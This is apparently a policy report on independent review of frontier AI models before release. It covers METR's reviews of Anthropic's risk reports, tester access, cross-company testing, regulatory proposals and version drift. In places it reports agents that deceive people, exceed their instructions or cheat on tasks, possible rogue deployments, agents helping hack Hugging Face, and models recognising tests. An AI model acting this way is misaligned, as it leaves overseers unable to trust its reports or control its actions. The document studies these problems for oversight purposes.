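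METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but its most important finding was that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own test results and because there were no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to describe the hypothetical improvements in tools as "modest", as the survey had, so it removed one significant and one minor issue when it updated its review. To fix the survey's design, Anthropic would still have to ask more people better questions.

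### The timing and terms of the reviews

| Subject | Review began | METR published | Length of review | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days | Both models were public before the review began |
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days | 35 days |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 days | 92 days |

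None of the three reviews could have affected the decision to release the model. By the time the last one appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR noted that both Anthropic's argument and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Readers in May 2026 therefore learned that Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of this kind, but not whether the same was true of Mythos.

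The reviews could have started earlier. METR needed only 14 days to produce a draft review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and 19 days to list its disagreements with the section on automated research. Discussion, revision and Anthropic's check before publication took up much of the remaining time. If Anthropic had finished its sabotage report three weeks before the release, it could have had METR's main criticisms in time to act on them.

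In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. Reviewers who report before release do not have that evidence, so they would need stronger tests to reach the same conclusion, or would have to express more doubt.

Anthropic also had some control over publication. Under a non-disclosure agreement, it read each review first to prevent leaks of confidential information. It changed nothing in 2025. In 2026 it also had a general right to veto the reviews, which it did not use. METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and made no redactions in the May review. METR could disclose that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements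 to cover only redactions. Readers would then have more reason to trust a review that supports a developer's conclusions, because they would know the company could not have suppressed a worse verdict.

Developers also choose whether to have a review at all. The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. Other companies' safety policies offer little more assurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, and seven companies scored zero for the role of internal audit. Companies may do more than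 their policies promise, but outsiders cannot hold them to those additional checks.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In its three reviews, METR responded to Anthropic's arguments. For the Frontier Risk Report (published on 19 May 2026, according to METR's *Featured Research*), METR chose the question and built the argument itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how their staff used those models.

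METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

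METR judged the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, four of them its own, along with information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges. In one challenge, agents tried to hack METR's systems, and in another they worked out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

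METR drew its evidence about motive mainly from real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately, and from agents cheating on its tasks. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's tests.

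This kind of assessment improves on reviewing a developer's report because the developer does not decide which risks to discuss, and because it covers models that only employees can use. A review tied to a public release would miss any harm a model does inside the company beforehand. METR was already planning in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and then combine the results into an assessment of the industry. METR considers this much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing one model on its release date.

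The project still depended on the companies, which took part voluntarily and supplied much of the evidence. An embedded assessment at Anthropic gave METR more direct evidence about that company's monitoring, but readers cannot inspect the confidential material behind the conclusions. METR's claim that the assessment was the most rigorous independent one of its kind comes from a progress report to its supporters.

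The findings also went out of date quickly. They covered February and March 2026, and METR published them about seven weeks later. It warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. By 26 August it was reporting on a real incident in which OpenAI's agents had taken part in hacking Hugging Face.

### What outside testers can examine

Independent testers can find faults that a developer missed or left out of its report, but only if the developer gives them enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

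| Access to the model | What testers can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test only the version that customers use | Nothing in time to influence the release |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning or a version trained without refusals | Signs of dangerous abilities and of ways around safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also train the model further on their own data, see how likely it was to choose each word, or inspect some internal signals | More precise measurements and a better estimate of the model's maximum ability |
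| White-box | Also examine and alter the model's internal workings in full | Hidden behaviours that may never appear in ordinary outputs |

A test score based on ordinary outputs depends partly on luck. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, testers who ask the question 100 times have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If they could see the probability the model assigns to each word, they could sometimes estimate the risk directly from far fewer attempts.

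Outside testers usually receive black-box access. Charnock and colleagues found examples of deeper access, such as letting testers train a model further on their own data, but no case of a developer giving outsiders white-box access to a model whose weights it kept private. A tester with deeper access could leak trade secrets or information that helps attackers. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having testers work on site. Charnock and colleagues therefore think developers could offer grey-box access now.

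Information can matter as much as access. A tester who can't see the system prompt may not know whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed to refuse. Government testers have received some of the most detailed information. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safeguards, explained how they worked, and shared known weaknesses and the scores that their filters assigned to particular messages. This helped the institutes target their search for weaknesses.

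Private evaluators have often had to rely on the developer's assurances. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but this assurance is less useful than the results themselves. Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that full reports and transcripts of internal tests would help outsiders distinguish this effect from honest behaviour.

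### How long testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have often given much less. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days of access before release. They relied on public documents available by January 2026, so they may have missed confidential arrangements, and practice may have changed since.

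In a week, testers can run existing benchmarks and try known ways around the safeguards. They usually cannot design a new test, build a harness suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The short time matters less when testers find something dangerous, because one convincing demonstration is enough to show that the danger exists.

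Nobody appears to have measured how many more faults testers find in four weeks than in one. The argument for more time is based on the work testers have to do, and it is strongest for agents. METR's hypothetical harness that runs a model 1,000 times would be slow to build and expensive to run. For a minor update, a week might be enough if the testers already have suitable tools and results from the previous version.

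Longer testing also takes more time from the developer's staff, who have to help the testers, and it may delay the release. If the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the testers may finish with results for a checkpoint that customers never use. Better access can save some time, because more precise measurements require fewer attempts. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access cannot fully replace another, and extra documents are of little use to testers who have no time to read them.

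### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers with their own large sets of tests can start testing each other's models quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do this in early summer 2025 and published their results on 27 August. Each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, so the tests could not affect those releases.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative, tried to preserve themselves or helped people cause harm. It also tested whether they had the skills to undermine safety evaluations and human oversight. The tests used simulated situations, with some safeguards outside the models switched off.

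PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, caused more concern, particularly because they were willing to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, describes the results of the exercise as mixed and reports that it examined how often models made things up and whether they obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading.

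VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models better than general chat models at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. This agreement is informative because the companies used different tests, but it concerns only a few models from 2025, so it does not show that reasoning always makes a model safer.

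Anthropic's favourable result for o3 and o4-mini is some evidence that it was not simply looking for faults in a competitor. If anything, a developer's own tests might favour its own models, because its staff may have used similar tests to improve them. METR later recommended that Anthropic set aside some tests that nobody may use in developing a model. Outside tests are also most useful when the developer has not already trained its model to pass them.

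Bowman and colleagues tested the models with some safeguards switched off, so their results reflect the models' own tendencies more than the protection customers had. It is also possible, as in Anthropic's tests of its own models, that the models recognized the simulated situations as tests.

By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model did substantially better on problems such as flattery and invented facts. That claim came from OpenAI's own evaluations, because the exchange with Anthropic had covered only earlier models.

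## Proposals and rules for review before an AI release

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which customers were already using. In June and July 2026, the heads of three AI companies proposed that outsiders examine frontier models before release. They disagreed about who should examine the models and who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release.

### What Musk, Hassabis and Amodei propose

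Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wants AI companies to review each other's models before release. In an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July, he suggested giving competitors a week or two with each new model. The leading companies would also hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) quotes his reasoning that "competitors can keep each other honest". Government would act only if a company ignored a serious warning, because Musk doubts that officials who do not build frontier models can judge whether one is ready. According to Asianet Newsable, he would include Chinese developers, and reviewers would flag risks to both Washington and Beijing.

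Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a different plan earlier that month, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by the government, that regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would probably pay most of the costs, and the board would include independent technical experts. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

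Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for more government power in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with aircraft and uses the US Federal Aviation Administration as its example of a regulator. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release.

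Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details, which are more cautious than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a system card when they release a model that is materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones, and a risk report at least every six months. They would also regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would read the full risk report, question the company, use its most capable models and publish a review.

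METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports worked in much the same way. The framework would make such reviews compulsory and let evaluators publish almost anything except confidential information, so the company would lose its veto. But the evaluator would review the latest risk report, which may be months old by the next release. A government agency could penalise a developer whose evaluator had too little time or access, though Anthropic does not propose a fixed number of days for the review.

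| | Musk | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Rival developers, including Chinese ones | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees | A government agency, or private evaluators who meet its standards |
| How long they get | One or two weeks | Up to 30 days | No fixed period, but enough for a thorough evaluation |
| What the public reads | Not specified | Developers' model cards; nothing specified about the body's findings | The evaluator's review, system cards and risk reports |
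| Who can stop a release | The developer, or government if the developer ignores a serious warning | The developer at first, later the standards body | The government, possibly only through a court |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, basically agree on a rough framework for outsiders to test frontier models before the public can use them. They agree much less about what should happen after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not block a release.

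### A serious fault three days before launch

Suppose a reviewer finds, three days before a launch, that a simple request gets past a model's safeguards and produces working attack software. The developer thinks it can retrain the model in two days and still launch on time.

Under Musk's plan, the rival would warn the developer, which would decide whether to wait. CNA reports that he told *The Economist* that a failure to address serious concerns "would be the moment for government to step in". But a developer working on a repair would be addressing the concerns, so it could launch on time with a repair that nobody outside the company had tested. To prevent this, the plan would need an agency to receive such warnings and a law letting it act within three days.

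In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, the developer would also decide whether to release a model that failed. In the compulsory phase, that model would stay off the US market, as a drug does until the FDA approves it. A review that had started 30 days before the launch would now be on day 27. Hassabis does not say whether the repaired model would get a new review, a short retest or neither, so the body would need a rule for late repairs.

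Amodei's essay implies that the government would block the release. Under the enforcement option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would act after finding one of four violations. Three concern missing documents or an inadequate evaluation, and the fourth is that a company's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A model three days from launch may not count as deployed unless the company's own staff are already using it. The agency might therefore have to wait until after the launch to seek a fine, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on the model's use.

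Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for any of these penalties, with temporary orders available if a catastrophe is imminent. A developer that expected such penalties would have a strong reason to postpone the launch. But they would deter only a developer that took the threat seriously, and they would cover only the four listed risks, so the agency could not seek them if the reviewer had found that the model gives dangerous medical advice.

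Something similar happened in June 2026, but after a launch. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when Amazon researchers got around one of Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them, as TechCentral reports. The US government then ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

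Anthropic argued that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing, and it restored access two weeks later. TechCentral suggests that Hassabis's body would have tested Fable before release and handled later flaws through an orderly repair. The body's tests might still have missed a request as innocent as this one. But a settled procedure would have given Anthropic a chance, before its customers lost access, to show that rival models did the same.

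The main objection to letting anyone stop a release is delay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for testing while Chinese developers faced no such constraint, according to Fortune (2026). The risk of queues is real, and drug companies had the same complaint about the FDA before their fees paid for more reviewers. But a rule confined to the largest developers would cover few releases, so a well-funded agency should be able to keep up. The point about China would be harder to answer, because a US agency can keep a Chinese model off the US market but cannot delay its release elsewhere.

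Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the opposite objection to Hassabis's voluntary phase. He argues that international standards bodies in finance succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. TechCentral quotes him as saying that without compulsion "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He is right in the three-day case, because a voluntary review leaves the decision with the company that would lose most from a delay.

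### Rival companies as reviewers

Musk's plan works only if competitors have the skill to find faults, want to find them, and can be trusted to protect secrets and report fairly.

There is a good case that rival developers have the skill to review each other's models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also builds its own models, found the flaw in Fable. But knowing how to build a model does not qualify someone to judge whether its answers would help a terrorist grow a virus. Governments have specialists in such questions and classified information about real threats, and the British and American testing institutes have already found faults that developers then fixed. Musk's low opinion of officials is therefore unfair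 to a well-staffed institute. Rivals have an advantage when time is short, because they already own large sets of tests and could start on the first day.

Companies might not have enough time to review each other's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before Musk's interview appeared. If each had reviewed the other three, every company would have carried out three reviews that month, each lasting one or two weeks. A company with that workload would be tempted to run only a standard set of tests.

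Competitors also have a motive to find faults, but as in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, they could be too harsh or too lenient. Regular reviews before release would strengthen both temptations, because a bad report could delay a launch. If one company delays its rival's launch in March, the rival can delay that company's launch in May, and after a few rounds both may prefer mild reports. The 2025 exchange could not delay any launch, so it does not show which temptation would be stronger.

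The best remedy is to require evidence that others can check. A reviewer would have to provide the exact inputs, settings and outputs, and a neutral tester would have to reproduce the result before anyone acted on it. This would expose invented or exaggerated faults. Leniency is harder to detect, though a reviewer would be embarrassed if customers found an obvious fault within hours of launch.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a rival with early access learns what the new model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. The rival could also train its own model on the outputs, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic's framework treats as an attack. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities and threats but not unreleased models, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and xAI is not a member.

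If a rival reviews a model before release, the developer could limit the damage by keeping the model on its own servers, recording every request and admitting only a small team that does no product work. Most of what that team learned would soon lose its value, because competitors can use the model once it is on sale. Reviewers also need a version without safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. The developer never sells that version, so a neutral tester seems a better recipient for it than a rival.

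Including Chinese companies adds a legal obstacle. The June order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a Chinese developer could not have inspected either model while the order was in force. A similar order could end an exchange of models at any time. Musk's idea still has merit because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall after release. An American reviewer who found a serious fault before publication could prevent harm that a later fix could not. The exchange could begin with models that neither government considers sensitive.

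Even with good evidence, a competitor could report unfairly by choosing which faults to emphasise. Readers would have particular reason to question a review of OpenAI by xAI, since Musk and Altman have been fighting in court over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Musk says they could set their differences aside. A fixed reporting format would help more than goodwill, especially if the reviewer had to list every test it ran and the developer could publish a reply with the review.

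Competition law is another difficulty. The United States and the EU prohibit agreements between rivals that unduly restrict competition. Regular calls about unreleased models could reveal launch dates and product plans, and a joint decision to hold back a model could look like an agreement to limit supply. Established companies could also use safety objections to delay a newcomer. Companies that cooperate could reply that the law allows competitors to work together on safety if the standards are objective and they share only the information needed for that purpose. Their position would be stronger if a neutral body received the findings, passed on only what concerned safety, and decided whether to delay a release.

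Such a body would closely resemble the one Hassabis proposes. It would reduce the danger of collusion but not remove it, because the industry would pay for it and Hassabis would even let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. The government would therefore have to actually supervise it. Rivals are useful as extra testers, but a neutral party should confirm their findings, and rivals should not decide whether a competitor's product goes on sale.

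### US government testing in late 2026

The main official text on US testing before release is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It concerns models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. It told several agencies to develop a classified method of measuring those abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

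Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets it early. The order counts the 30 days back from this early release, although Newsday (2026) describes them as coming before public release. The government may therefore finish well before the public launch, and the developer may change the model in between. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering a week.

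Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or advance approval. If government testers found the imaginary fault three days before a launch, the order would give them no power to stop the launch. They could warn the developer, and officials could turn to other laws, as they did with Fable.

The agencies completed the detailed framework at the start of August. The White House does not plan to publish it and will give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The threshold for coverage is also secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing would be covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework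 was still unpublished on 10 September.

Governments have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. These reasons do not apply to the rules on how long testers get, what happens when they find a fault, or whether they must retest a repaired model. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has examined a model or only had the opportunity to do so.

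In practice the government has influenced releases more than the order suggests. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI temporarily limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. DW quotes Altman as saying he disliked "the government picking the customers", though he did not object to extensive safety testing. Hassabis said his company was also discussing its new models with the government, but that handling releases case by case was not sustainable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*.

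By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had separate voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hatheway doubts the centre's independence because it describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. Anthropic says it submits its systems to the centre and to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment. The centre seems to have changed its name since, because in October NIST listed a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence among the publishers of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these practices cover preparing for AI agents that exceed their instructions during training and evaluation, and include using independent external auditors.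 The practices do not create a review before release.

In another voluntary agreement, six companies signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent board committee should also meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

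None of these dates is tied to the release of a model. Each company also hires its own auditor, as FIGG hired the firm that checked its bridge in Miami. The auditors could still be useful if they can report bad news directly to the board committee and the companies cannot cut the auditors' budgets in response.

### The European code and the state laws

European rules are closer to a review of a particular release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a July 2025 code of practice describes one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act also binds developers that do not sign. A company that signs promises to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report describes the company's tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining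 risk acceptable.

The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the model. A company may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and found no one suitable. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow. The company also publishes a summary of its report if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details.

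The code sets 20 business days as a minimum for most evaluations, whereas Hassabis and the US order allow about the same amount of time as a maximum. Only a minimum gives testers grounds to refuse to sign off after five days.

The AI Office does not have to approve the model before launch, so it has no deadline for reviewing it. In the three-day case, the company itself would judge whether the risk was still acceptable, and it would have promised not to go ahead if it wasn't. Its report would have to account for the evaluators' work. If the Commission later disagreed, it could ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. European customers would have some protection, but mostly after release.

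California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by stating that no outsider had tested the model. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

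New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws make developers disclose more, but officials do not examine a model before release. Amodei describes them and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported while the risks were still uncertain. He now considers transparency insufficient.

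Of the three states, only Illinois will also require independent audits, starting in 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, keeps proper records and gives its testers the access it promised. These practices carry over from one model to the next, so the findings can stay useful for months.

An annual audit may provide little information about models released after it ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Opus 5 in July. An audit that ended in January would have covered none of them, and one the following January would have come almost a year after Opus 4.6 was released. Auditors could reduce this gap by checking, for a sample of the year's releases, how long outside testers had, which faults they reported, and whether the company released the model before anyone had retested the fixes.

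## Whether a finding still holds after the software changes

An annual audit may miss a release altogether. A review of one particular release has a different weakness, because the developer can change the model or the software around it as soon as the reviewers have finished. The argument against relying on a single review has four premises:

1. A test is evidence about the configuration that the testers used.
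2. What users get differs from that configuration at release or soon afterwards.
3. Such differences can alter the result.
4. Only repeating the review shows which of them do.

Therefore, the argument runs, a review before release tells us little about the system in use.

The premises don't fully support this conclusion. If changes can alter a result but seldom do, an old review will usually still be a good guide. The conclusion therefore depends on how often ordinary changes alter results, by how much, and whether anyone can predict which ones will.

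### Six kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Finding most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| New training | The developer trains the model further on users' feedback | Almost any |
| New instructions | The developer rewrites the system prompt | How the model treats customers |
| New tools or harness | The model can now carry its reasoning from one request to the next | That a task is beyond the model |
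| Altered safeguards | The developer relaxes a filter that was blocking harmless requests | How often harmful requests get through |
| More computing per answer | A customer pays for longer attempts at a task | That a task is beyond the model |
| New ways of using the same model | People start asking a chatbot for personal advice | That the tests covered the main risks |

A new use is the hardest of these to notice, because the software has not changed. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Tests that covered a model's main uses in 2024 could therefore have missed an important one by 2025, even if the model had stayed the same.

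Developers do not announce every change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent updates" for undisclosed changes that materially affect what users experience. They point out that current rules mostly concern the model's weights, while many changes occur in the software around them. The same model can also differ from one seller to another. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default filters the inputs and outputs of OpenAI's models in a way that OpenAI's own developer service does not.

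### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose testers ask a model for attack software in 300 different ways, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.0099, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million such requests. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

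The calculation assumes that the 300 requests are a fair sample of the requests the claim covers, and that one configuration answered them all. If the testers wrote every request in English, they have no upper limit on the failure rate for requests in Welsh. If the developer then retrains the model, they have no limit for the new version either. Its failure rate might be unchanged or might be 20 per cent, and the testers cannot tell which from the 300 old answers.

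The first premise is therefore correct, and professional evaluators agree with it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to use a test to learn much about settings other than the one tested. But a result can still be evidence about another configuration if there is a separate reason to think the two configurations are alike. Doctors make the same kind of inference when they give a drug to people who were not in the trial, though they have the advantage that the drug itself has not changed.

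### The tested version and the product

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave the model to selected companies on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one that the companies received. Some of the first published test results, including AISI's, came from the early checkpoint. AISI's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use.

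Outsiders eventually found out about the difference in that case, but usually they can't check. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for instance, uses names that cover a series of versions and does not specify which dated version produced the scores. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version, though some scores for dangerous abilities came from other internal checkpoints.

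One person did the scoring and a co-author checked it against the evidence. Both used only public information. The results show that outsiders have to trust the companies to sell the same thing they tested, but do not show that any company is selling something different.

An obvious reply to the second premise is to keep the product fixed. A business can often choose a version of a model identified by its date and continue using it after newer ones appear. Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the software is identical. Developers who keep their weights secret could publish similar codes, but customers would have to trust that the code belonged to the model that answered them.

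Fixed versions solve only part of the problem. The developer may still alter the filters or instructions around a fixed set of weights, and it will eventually retire the version. People who use an ordinary chatbot usually can't choose a fixed version. Of the seven companies in the sample with both a chatbot and a service for developers, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. A fixed version also keeps its faults, so if someone discovers a way around its safeguards, customers who want the repair have to accept a change. Fixed versions therefore best suit a business that has tested a model for one narrow purpose, and are least useful for judging what the general public will get.

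### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested both checkpoints of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

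It is tempting to conclude that the model had become twice as good, but the sample is too small for that. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, starts from the assumption that the checkpoints are equally able and that the nine successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance. A split at least as uneven as three and six would then occur about 37 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.37). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. That would be expensive, since it allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

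The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Even this is weak evidence by itself of a difference between the checkpoints. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts and failed them all, the p-value would be about 0.21.

However, a result that could be due to chance does not show that the checkpoints were equally capable. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the early checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the newer one was about seven months ahead of the general trend. The 90 per cent interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, and the comparison includes some of AISI's own results, but the improvement was probably real. If AISI had relied only on its ten attempts with each checkpoint, it could have wrongly concluded that the update made no difference. A repeat test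 after an update has to be large enough to detect a change that matters.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on it was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

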